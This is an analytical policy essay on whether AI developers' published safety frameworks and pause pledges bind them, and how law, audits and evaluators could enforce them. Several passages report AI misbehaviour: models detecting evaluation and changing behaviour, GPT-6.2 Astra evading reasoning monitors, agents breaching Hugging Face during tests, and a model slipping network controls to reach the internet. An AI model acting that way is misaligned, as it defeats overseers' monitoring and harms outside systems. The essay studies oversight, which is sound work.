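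Test results are also becoming weaker evidence of how a model will behave in ordinary use, because recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour (Rost, 2026, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*). According to Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, than in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the finding.

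### How to read a framework for binding force

A well-designed safety framework can still have no effect if the company doesn't follow it. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) therefore separately assesses whether a framework would keep risks acceptable if followed and whether the company is likely to follow it. That likelihood depends partly on how difficult the commitments are to meet and whether the staff responsible for them have enough power.

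Much of this is visible in the policy's text. A binding framework needs a trigger specific enough for outsiders to recognise, and must name who decides whether a model has met it. The exceptions and the power to amend the rule matter as much as the rule itself. The table compares Anthropic's policy before it dropped its pledge to pause, the July 2026 version without the pledge, and OpenAI's framework of April 2025.

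| | Anthropic, before version 3.0 | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When must the company stop? | A model reaches a threshold before the required safeguards are ready | A model could automate AI research, safeguards fall short, and either Anthropic has a clear lead or all its close rivals have strong safeguards | A model reaches a "Critical" level of capability and OpenAI hasn't yet specified adequate safeguards |
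| Who decides? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy | The same two, plus the board and the trust if the case for going ahead relies heavily on rivals' risks | OpenAI's leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee |
| What is the main exception? | A rival passes the threshold without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead | A rival releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards |
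| Who can change the policy? | The board, after consulting the trust | The board, after consulting the trust | OpenAI's leaders, advised by the safety group |

In all three columns, the people who would have to stop also judge whether they need to. This is partly unavoidable because only the developer has full access to its models.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's early policies committed it not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. But a footnote in the 2024 version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without them, provided Anthropic admitted the danger and pressed the US government to act. The default was still to stop, and Anthropic would have had to justify going ahead.

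Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, turned some of its old unilateral commitments into recommendations for the whole industry, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. In the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe.

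In two situations, Anthropic still promises to delay a model that can automate AI research. If it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until it can do the same. Because the second promise requires evidence about every such rival, one secretive rival is enough to release Anthropic from it. If there are four such rivals, and each independently has an 80% chance of providing the evidence, all four will do so only 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

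A conditional promise is also easier for careless leaders to make. The careless developer in the earlier example would gain 6 and lose 10 by adopting the restriction. If the restriction applies only 41% of the time, the average loss falls to about 4, which is less than the gain, so the developer will adopt it.

The change in default doesn't show that Anthropic's leaders are careless. A pause that sends customers to a riskier developer might do harm, as they argue, and careful leaders who came to believe this would also change the policy. But the timing leaves room for doubt. In a log of changes, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged on 10 February that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed the old policy's threshold for automating AI research. Two weeks later it replaced the policy. In a smaller example from May 2025, Anthropic changed its stricter security standard so that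 it no longer covered theft by any sophisticated insider, eight days before it first applied that standard to a model. Anthropic said that insiders added little to the risks in question, which may be true.

Amendments have also tightened the policy. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of the company's Risk Reports, the regular assessments that version 3.0 introduced, and to approve the reviewers. The trust must explicitly approve a report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that rivals pose. This gives the trust a veto that it lacks over ordinary releases, although the board could remove it by amending the policy.

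Anthropic published four amendments within five months of version 3.0. It had previously promised the unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance, but in the July version it guarantees them to at least 200 employees, roughly 4% of the about 5,300 it had in September. Anthropic said some information had become too sensitive to share widely, but fewer people can now notice if the public version leaves out something important.

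### OpenAI reaches its own red line

OpenAI loosened its framework in April 2025. It had previously said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced this limit with two levels of capability. A "High" model needs safeguards before release, and a "Critical" model also needs them during development. OpenAI would "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified the safeguards.

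OpenAI also added a clause that lets it lower its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must announce the change publicly, judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 10 and a rival's rate 3. OpenAI could lower its own to 4 and still meet the last condition, so the least careful developer would largely set the standard. The duty to announce the change is more useful, because xAI's case showed how long an unannounced reversal can go unnoticed.

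On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It confirmed this on 1 September in *Path to Astra* and began releasing the model two days later.

The framework predicted OpenAI's conduct only roughly. OpenAI paused some training and Astra-related work in August, but other work continued. Whether this counted as halting development depends on when OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards, which OpenAI itself judged. The 2025 framework also said OpenAI expected to update the document before any model became Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still rewriting it on 18 August, so Astra had probably become Critical before the update was finished.

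*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 post, had already criticized the vagueness, calling it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for safeguards against misuse. The post also described the Critical threshold for cybersecurity as extremely high, yet Astra met it within 17 months. Developers can easily set a threshold that seems distant, but when a model crosses it, they may have to decide within a few weeks what it means.

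### Scoring promises against conduct

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) used a detailed rubric to score 16 companies on eight commitments they had made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. The scores were based on what each company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights, the files that would let a thief run a model, was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

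These scores measure proof of compliance rather than compliance itself. By Grossman's logic, a company that had kept its promise would say so, so a zero suggests that it hadn't. But companies have a good reason not to disclose security details, which could help attackers. Some of the 11 companies may have protected their weights well, so the low average is more worrying for promises that a company could safely prove it had kept.

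For its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute asks independent experts to grade developers on evidence it collects from public sources and a company survey. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five received some form of D, and none of the eight did better than a D for its plans to control much more powerful systems. The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, which may influence what it asks. The overall grades also mix policies with practice, so they can't show whether a good policy leads to good practice.

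xAI provides a simpler test, because it set itself a deadline. In February 2025 it published a draft safety framework and promised a revised version within three months. It took about six. Missing a deadline for a document is a small failure, but keeping to it would have cost xAI very little.

Anthropic has reported lapses in its first year under its safety policy. It finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. It considered the risk from these lapses minimal, and then extended the interval between tests from three months to six. Such admissions are more believable than reassurance, but they concern procedures, and following procedures is much easier than holding back a product.

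Rost compared six ways of governing AI, from rules on sentencing software to developers' voluntary commitments, and described the commitments as the weakest design. The definition of accountability he uses requires information, a competent body that can demand explanations, and the power to impose consequences. Safety frameworks mostly supply information. Rost made all the ratings himself and treats the patterns he found as hypotheses, so his paper offers a useful way to think about the problem but little independent evidence of what companies do.

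### What happened after the Business Roundtable's promise

Companies outside AI have made similar promises. In August 2019, the chief executives of 181 large US companies signed a statement by the Business Roundtable, a business lobby, committing them to benefit customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders.

In 2019, chief executives in the Business Roundtable signed a statement committing their companies to serve all stakeholders. For *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), Bebchuk and Tallarita asked the companies who had approved the decision to sign. Of the 48 that replied, only one said its board had. Boards normally approve major changes of direction, so most of these chief executives probably didn't think they were making one. In a later paper, they examined what the companies did over the next two years. Most kept corporate guidelines that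 put shareholders first. When shareholders proposed changes to put the statement into practice, companies generally replied that the statement didn't require any changes.

Raghunandan and Rajgopal, in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, compared signatories with other companies in the same industries. Signatories broke environmental and labour laws more often and paid more in penalties. Companies with poor records may have had the most to gain from a better image, so the difference doesn't show that signing made them worse. Outsiders should expect such companies to sign when they give up nothing by making the promise.

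Safety frameworks are more substantial than the Roundtable's statement. They run to dozens of pages and name responsible staff, and Anthropic's board must approve changes to its policy. Still, the Roundtable evidence is a good reason not to think better of a company merely because it has signed a commitment.

### Were the pauses of 2026 voluntary?

Stopping work costs money and causes delays, so a pause may be better evidence than a policy. Several of the pauses in 2026 followed a July incident in which OpenAI's agents, during a test of their hacking abilities, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then checked its records and found that its models had also breached real systems during tests.

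| Month in 2026 | What the developer stopped | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's test results |
| August | Anthropic said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, along with outside cybersecurity tests | The breaches by its own models |
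| September | OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days | A model in training got around network controls and reached the internet |
| September | OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Concerns from its own researchers |
| November | Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks | No incident, according to Dario Amodei |

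A pause is evidence that a developer is careful only if careless developers would have been less likely to pause. Suppose that after a public incident 95% of careful developers would pause, but so would 70% of careless ones, because they fear lawsuits, regulators and resignations. If an observer was 40% confident that a developer was careful, a pause should raise that to only 48%. Now suppose that, without an incident, 30% of careful developers would pause and 5% of careless ones. A pause should then raise the observer's confidence from 40% to 80%. These percentages are guesses, but they show why the circumstances of a pause matter as much as its length.

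By this reasoning, the August pauses are weak evidence of either company's aims. Axios reports that OpenAI told reporters its new measures were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face break-in. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two developments as background, the break-in and Astra's test results. The test results are the more reassuring of the two, since OpenAI produced and published them itself.

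The 11-day halt described in IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* also followed an incident, in which a model briefly reached the internet. Outsiders might never have learned of it, so OpenAI had somewhat more choice about how to respond than it had after the break-in. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI said the halt hurt it competitively. But OpenAI could keep selling its existing models during the halt, and 11 days is short compared with the months it takes to develop a new one.

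OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence. Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* attributes the decision to worries raised by OpenAI's researchers, and no law or outside body had blocked the release. However, OpenAI was already under heavy scrutiny, and a second public accident would have been very damaging. OpenAI also gave up fairly little. It had planned to release the model in October and released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Mowshowitz reports that in some tests the replacement was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading OpenAI's monitoring of its reasoning, so the delay doesn't seem to have solved every problem.

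Some safety measures continue to burden a developer after a pause ends. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20%. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026), published in November, says that new safety requirements also slow the company's releases. If OpenAI still accepts the overhead and delays in a year, when the break-in is no longer in the news, that will reveal more about its leaders than anything it did in August.

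Anthropic's November delay is the best candidate for a free choice. Amodei said that the company moved the work from November to January to improve the model's security and alignment (how reliably it acts as its developers intend), and that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the decision. Outsiders can't check his explanation. A shortage of computing power or an unfinished design could also have delayed the work, and it will be some time before customers notice a six-week delay this early in development. The delay pledges in Anthropic's current policy don't seem to have required it either. Anthropic did more than its policy called for, unlike OpenAI, which may have done less than its own framework called for in August.

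A company can also hold back a release without holding back development. According to Exame, employees of both companies told Axios that some new models might never reach the public, but the companies could keep using those models in their own research. A company that did this would lose sales but keep much of its competitive advantage. Anthropic has also announced that it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. This addresses the problem directly, though two weeks is not long.

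### Amodei's promise on listing day

In a statement that Hindustan Times published, Amodei promised on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, that the company would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe." He added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure."

As written, this promise is stronger than the company's safety policy because it has no exception for competitors, but it is also far less specific. Amodei didn't say how much confidence is enough or who has to have it, and he named no test that would show he had broken it. The promise therefore has no baseline, in Schelling's terms, and careless leaders could call themselves confident after a week.

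Amodei has proposed slowing frontier AI development, but as Mowshowitz reads the proposal, Anthropic will carry out only one part of it alone, which is to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. He reads the core business plan in Anthropic's prospectus as "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. If he is right about the plan, Anthropic has a strong reason to train quickly.

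Amodei's promise and the prospectus are compatible as long as Anthropic can become confident in its models about as fast as its rivals release theirs. They conflict if a rival is about to take the lead and Anthropic still has doubts. Anthropic would then have to wait to keep the promise, but the reasoning in the prospectus and the safety policy would give it grounds to continue. Outsiders should probably give the prospectus more weight, because companies can face legal penalties for misleading investors in a prospectus, so Anthropic had good reason to word it carefully.

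### The argument between Calvin and Amodei

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, put the case against Anthropic in a list of nine criticisms, and Amodei answered at length. Mowshowitz published the reply with a commentary. Four of Calvin's points concerned the company's push for better AI:

- an in-house chip team
- computing deals worth $500 billion
- heavy spending on speeding up AI research
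- Claude's lead role in 26% of its AI development work

Calvin also objected that Anthropic had abandoned its unilateral pause pledge and had written a weaker compliance framework with no binding rules on models it uses internally. His other complaints were about politics. Anthropic had told Congress that its models' break-ins were best understood as a result of misconfigured tests, a claim it later took back. It had said that "you can't do safety from second place". It had also shared a draft bill that would override parts of state AI law and, in his view, make it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model.

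Amodei replied that Anthropic had done many things in the past year that helped safety and hurt its business. It had backed California's AI safety law, SB 53, when regulation was unpopular. It had kept its most capable models from general release between February and June, and he thought this had probably lost it much of a several-month lead. Its filters against biological weapons were strict enough to annoy legitimate biologists, and competitors advertised their own more permissive models. Anthropic refused to sell to companies under Chinese control, supported limits on chip exports despite objections from partners it depended on, and clashed publicly with the US Department of War in February 2026.

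He accepted that Anthropic could have handled the three political matters better, and took responsibility for them. He regarded the chips, computing deals and research spending as ordinary business that came before his call to slow frontier AI development, and defended the changes to the safety policy as necessary flexibility. He mainly argued that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry by showing that responsible development works, and can do so far more effectively if it is at the front.

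Spence's test is whether a careless company would have had to give up more than a careful one to do these things. The biology filters are good evidence by this test. They drive away customers every day and bring little publicity, and rivals' advertising confirms that they are a real handicap. The months of limited release are good evidence too, although they also brought attention and gave Anthropic time to build safeguards it would have needed anyway. Support for SB 53 and for export limits is weaker evidence, because those rules burden Anthropic's competitors too. Mowshowitz agrees that the acts on Amodei's list were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to act in several cases.

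Calvin's evidence has the opposite weakness. Careful leaders might also buy chips, sign computing deals and automate research to stay at the front, so those actions are weak evidence. The abandoned pledge is stronger evidence because it was Anthropic's only promise to stop regardless of its position in the race, subject to the footnote about rivals.

The two lists therefore conflict less than they seem to. Amodei shows that Anthropic will give up revenue, and even part of a lead, for safety, but not that it would accept second place. His theory of how Anthropic does good gives it a reason not to. The delay to its next model, which came a month after this exchange, would be much stronger evidence if a rival overtook Anthropic before January and Anthropic still took whatever extra time the model needed.

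## What makes a published commitment enforceable or checkable?

Suppose a developer publishes a commitment not to deploy a model above threshold X without safeguard Y, and then does so. The developer will face consequences only if someone discovers the breach and someone has the power to punish it. A regulator can't fine a company for a breach it doesn't know about, and an auditor who finds one may have nobody to tell except the company's own board. Most existing law provides for punishment but does little to ensure that breaches are discovered.

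### What shareholders could claim

If the sentence had appeared in Anthropic's prospectus, people who bought shares in the offering could sue over it. They would have to show that it was untrue or misleading at the time and that it would have mattered to a reasonable investor, but not that Anthropic meant to deceive them. Breaking a promise later doesn't make it false when it was made, so the buyers would need evidence that Anthropic's leaders never intended to keep it or that they left out something important. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion can mislead investors if it omits facts that undercut it. By similar reasoning, Anthropic could be liable if it already knew that Y wouldn't be ready in time for a planned launch.

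The amount the buyers could recover depends on the share price. Anthropic sold about 1.1 billion shares at $83. If the price had fallen to $75 when the buyers sued, they could claim up to $8 a share, or about $8.8 billion, less any part of the fall that Anthropic could attribute to something else. But under securities law, investors can recover for a broken safety promise only if they lose money by it, and releasing a profitable model without its safeguard might well raise the share price.

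Courts also dismiss claims about promises that are too vague. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive resigned in 2010 after breaking the ethics code the company had publicly championed. Shareholders sued, but a federal appeals court rejected their claim in 2017 because such a code is aspirational. The mining company Massey Energy published more specific information, including accident rates, along with claims about putting safety first. An explosion at one of its mines killed 29 people in 2010. A judge allowed the shareholders' suit to proceed, and it settled for $265 million. The sentence about X and Y is closer to Massey's accident rates if X and Y are clearly defined. Dario Amodei's promise on listing day to take "as long as is necessary" is closer to the ethics code. Investors who sued over it would usually also have to prove that he knew it was misleading or was reckless about it.

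Claims about the past are easier to test. Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, quotes the founders' letter in the prospectus, which describes holding back Anthropic's most capable model as "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors." Investors could compare that claim with the company's sales records and internal forecasts.

Detailed risk warnings make it harder for investors to win lawsuits over the dangers a company described, but they are also useful admissions. According to Gadinis, Anthropic warned that its monitoring doesn't cover all uses of its models, and that it may lose sight of its own processes as Claude writes most of its code. A warning can mislead investors if it presents something as merely possible when it has already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet on this ground over a security flaw the company had found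 but not disclosed.

### What customers could claim

Consumer law covers promises that lead people to buy a product. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choice, and it doesn't have to prove that the company intended to mislead them. For example, a bank might have chosen a model because of the developer's misleading promise about a safeguard.

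The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception. Instead, it obtains an order and can seek fines if the company breaks it. Facebook agreed to such an order over its privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking it. A developer could therefore break its first safety promise fairly cheaply and still have good reason to keep the next one.

States can be quicker to impose penalties. California's attorney general can seek up to $2,500 for each violation of the state's unfair competition law, and each misleading advertisement or leaflet may count separately. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, mostly on this basis, for its marketing of pelvic implants. Private individuals can use the same law only if they lost money or property because of the deception. Someone harmed by a model would have to rely on other law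 unless the developer's promise had led them to pay for it.

### Public benefit law and the price of a lawsuit

Anthropic's directors have a legal duty to consider the public as well as shareholders. Gadinis reports that a Delaware court confirmed this duty for public benefit corporations in July 2026, in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*. But the duty is easy to satisfy under Delaware law, because directors only need to be informed, have no conflict of interest and make a decision that some person of sound judgment could approve. A board that released the model without Y after reading a memo on the competition would probably satisfy the duty.

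Only shareholders can enforce the duty. In a private company they need at least 2% of the shares, while in a listed one they need the lesser of 2% or $2 million worth. At the offer price, 2% of Anthropic's issued shares was worth about $22 billion, so the listing cut the required holding by a factor of about 11,000, to $2 million, or about 24,100 shares. Several shareholders can combine their holdings to reach the threshold, so a campaign group with a few wealthy supporters could now afford to bring a case. OpenAI is still private, so a group would need $10 billion of its shares if the company were worth $500 billion.

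People affected by a model have no such right. Under Delaware's statute, directors owe them no duty merely because the company's public benefit purpose or its conduct concerns them. Someone injured by a model could sue for negligence, and the broken promise might help prove that the developer knew of the danger, but that remedy comes only after the injury. OpenAI's undertakings to two attorneys general are unusual because officials who hold no shares can enforce them before anyone is hurt.

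### California turns a policy into a duty

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), comes closest to making a published commitment itself enforceable. Since 1 January 2026, it has required any developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must cover catastrophic risks, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. If a developer breaks its own framework, only California's attorney general can sue, seeking up to $1 million per violation.

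To win, the attorney general would have to prove that the model had passed threshold X, that the developer had deployed it, and that Y was missing. The first is easy to prove if X is a score on a named test, but much harder if X is something like "significant help to an attacker", because the developer did the testing and can argue about what counts as significant. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they set thresholds but doesn't require the thresholds to be precise. It also defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, so the developer could use the model in its own research without breaking the promise.

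SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how they follow their frameworks. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, lawmakers added an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

The attorney general still has to discover the breach. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, and predicts that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. SB 53 does bar employers from punishing employees who assess or manage the most serious risks for reporting violations to the attorney general. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal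 channel and update them monthly on what the company has done about a report. According to the legislature's analysis, lawmakers removed contractors from these protections, so an outside specialist who spots the missing safeguard may risk more by reporting it than an employee would.

### Changing the policy instead of breaking it

A developer that wants to release the model without Y can amend its framework instead of breaking it. SB 53 allows changes as long as the developer publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. The law sets no minimum standard for the justification and doesn't require anyone outside the company to accept it.

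The notice can also come after the release. Suppose a developer deletes the sentence about X and Y on 1 March, releases the model on 2 March and publishes the amended framework on 31 March. It would have met the 30-day deadline, although the attorney general could argue that the published version still applied on 2 March. The developer would also have to publish a summary of its risk assessments by the day of the release, which might reveal the change. If the law instead required developers to publish a weaker framework 30 days before using it, outsiders would at least have time to object.

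The $1 million penalty therefore applies mainly to developers that break a rule without changing it first. It may penalize careless or rushed breaches, but a company that plans ahead can avoid it. A safety policy is somewhat better protected if only the board can amend it, after consulting the trust, than if managers can, and that protection comes from the company's own governance.

In the list that Mowshowitz published, Nathan Calvin called Anthropic's frontier compliance framework weaker than its scaling policy. If SB 53 applies only to the compliance framework, Anthropic can break a promise in its scaling policy without paying a fine. However, the law defines a framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the scaling policy seems to fit that description too. The law's ban on misleading statements about risk management would cover false claims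 about either document.

### Other laws, and what their fines amount to

New York's RAISE Act, as amended by New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), contains nearly the same duty to follow one's own framework and the same 30-day rule. It gives developers 72 hours to report serious safety incidents, compared with California's usual 15 days, and lets a new state office add further reporting requirements. Private parties cannot sue under the act. Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly outside audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have together set a de facto national standard, because developers of the most advanced models will operate in all of them.

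The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, whatever their own policies promise. To help show that they comply, developers can sign a voluntary code of practice, which involves writing a safety framework and following it. A developer that deleted a commitment from its safety policy would still have to convince the European Commission that it was dealing with the risk. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

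The table compares the largest fines with Anthropic's sales, which were running at $81 billion a year in October 2026, or about $9.2 million an hour.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Largest fine | Time Anthropic takes to sell that much |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | $1 million per violation | 6.5 minutes |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 6.5 minutes, then 19 minutes |
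| Illinois SB 315 | Some duties start on 1 January 2027, frameworks and audits on 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 6.5 minutes, then 19 minutes |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties began in August 2025, and powers to fine in August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is higher | 11 days |

The Illinois fine amounts come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. New York originally planned fines of $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Even $30 million is little more than three hours of Anthropic's sales. The EU fine is the only one of the four that grows with the developer's revenue. It is based on the previous year's revenue, so a fast-growing company would pay less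 than the last column suggests.

SB 53 doesn't define what counts as one violation, so the state fines could add up if a court counted each day or each customer separately. At $1 million a day, a developer that left a model on the market without Y for three months would owe about $90 million, less than Anthropic's sales in ten hours.

### Could federal law override the states?

Congress could replace these state laws but hasn't. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the main attempts to override them over the past year have been an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed FTC statement, none of which is a statute. The executive order, signed in December 2025, set up a group of government lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court.

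The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the same areas that the California, New York and Illinois laws cover. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would let more protective state laws survive. The full text wasn't yet public at the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

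If that version passed, someone would have to decide which laws are more protective, which may not be obvious. The sponsors' earlier draft, described in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), required audits every six months by licensed auditors, with fines up to $1 million per violation per day. It was stricter than Illinois's rule, but it would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it, and until then it would have blocked state rules on how companies build AI. At a debate reported in Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026), Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI." Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, replied that companies need one national standard.

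### Why checking matters more than the fine

A small fine can still be useful if the case reveals a breach. Under the earlier condition, F + p × R > G, a developer keeps a rule if the formal cost of dropping it (F) plus the expected reputational loss (p × R) exceeds the gain (G). Suppose a new model would raise Anthropic's sales by 5%, and skipping safeguard Y would let it launch four weeks earlier. The gain would be about $310 million in extra sales, so adding $1 million to the formal cost hardly matters. If outsiders have a 10% chance of noticing the breach, the reputational loss would have to be about $3.1 billion to prevent it. If an audit raises that chance to 50%, about $0.6 billion would be enough.

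*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as letting companies design their own safety practices while governments check their claims, and concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluation and assessment. SB 53 doesn't require outside audits, although its vetoed predecessor, SB 1047, originally included them. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, predicted that audits could return under California's next governor (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026).

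Independent experts are also hard to find and keep. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the former member of Anthropic's trust, co-wrote Ziosi's report and now works at Anthropic. One of the report's advisers has moved to OpenAI. The report discloses both moves, and neither suggests bad faith, but people who hope to work for a developer may be reluctant to criticise it.

### Who chooses the checker?

Illinois has the most detailed rules. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, though the developer can require it to read them on site without taking notes. Its report must describe any material deviation from the law,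 including failures to follow the framework. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and the state's copy can also have redactions.

Such an auditor would have a good chance of discovering that Y was missing. But it doesn't have to judge whether Y was a sensible safeguard, and the developer can choose a different auditor the following year. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested the effect of making auditors more independent in a 2013 paper on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and these auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their work. These auditors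 were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution. AI risk is harder to measure than smoke, so auditors of AI developers may have even more room to please their clients.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026 by Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, also relies on checkers the companies choose. It has four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives their reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it adds no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. Crowell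 & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page.

A signatory could hire an evaluator, learn that Y was missing and share the finding only with its board. But if it told the public that the evaluator had found no problems, SB 53's ban on misleading statements might apply. According to the accord, it may make sense to turn its steps "into laws or regulations" as the technology evolves (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*).

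METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has reviewed one of Anthropic's Risk Reports. According to Mowshowitz, it questioned the methodology but agreed that the risk was low. A reviewer's reassurance is more believable when it also criticises the developer in public. METR says it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has used free access to models and computing credits. It still depends on developers for access, and a developer that disliked its criticism could look for a less critical reviewer next time. At Anthropic, the trust can request reviews and approve reviewers, which makes that a little harder.

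Embedded evaluators could see more than reviewers who receive a finished report. An embedded evaluator might notice in April that work due before a June release was behind schedule, while an annual auditor might not discover this until the following January. But embedded evaluators may also come to see problems as their colleagues do, or hesitate to raise them for fear of losing access. Anthropic's promise to bring in embedded evaluators will be stronger evidence if their contracts let them publish without the company's approval and prevent it from removing them because of their findings.

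| Checker | Who chooses, pays and can replace it? | What can it see? | Can it publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois auditor | The developer | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit | The developer publishes a redacted report |
| Evaluator under the White House Accord | The developer | Whatever the developer agrees to show it | The accord requires only a report to a board committee |
| METR, reviewing a Risk Report | Anthropic gives access, but METR takes no payment | The report and the evidence Anthropic shares | Yes, subject to any agreed redactions |
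| Embedded evaluator | Anthropic, unless its contract limits this | Work in progress inside the company | Depends on the contract |
| Expert appointed under the EU AI Act | The European Commission | The model, if necessary including its source code | The Commission decides, within confidentiality rules |

All of these checkers except the last depend on the developer for their appointment. The licensed auditors in the federal draft would be partly independent, because a developer would hire them but they could presumably lose their licences for poor work.

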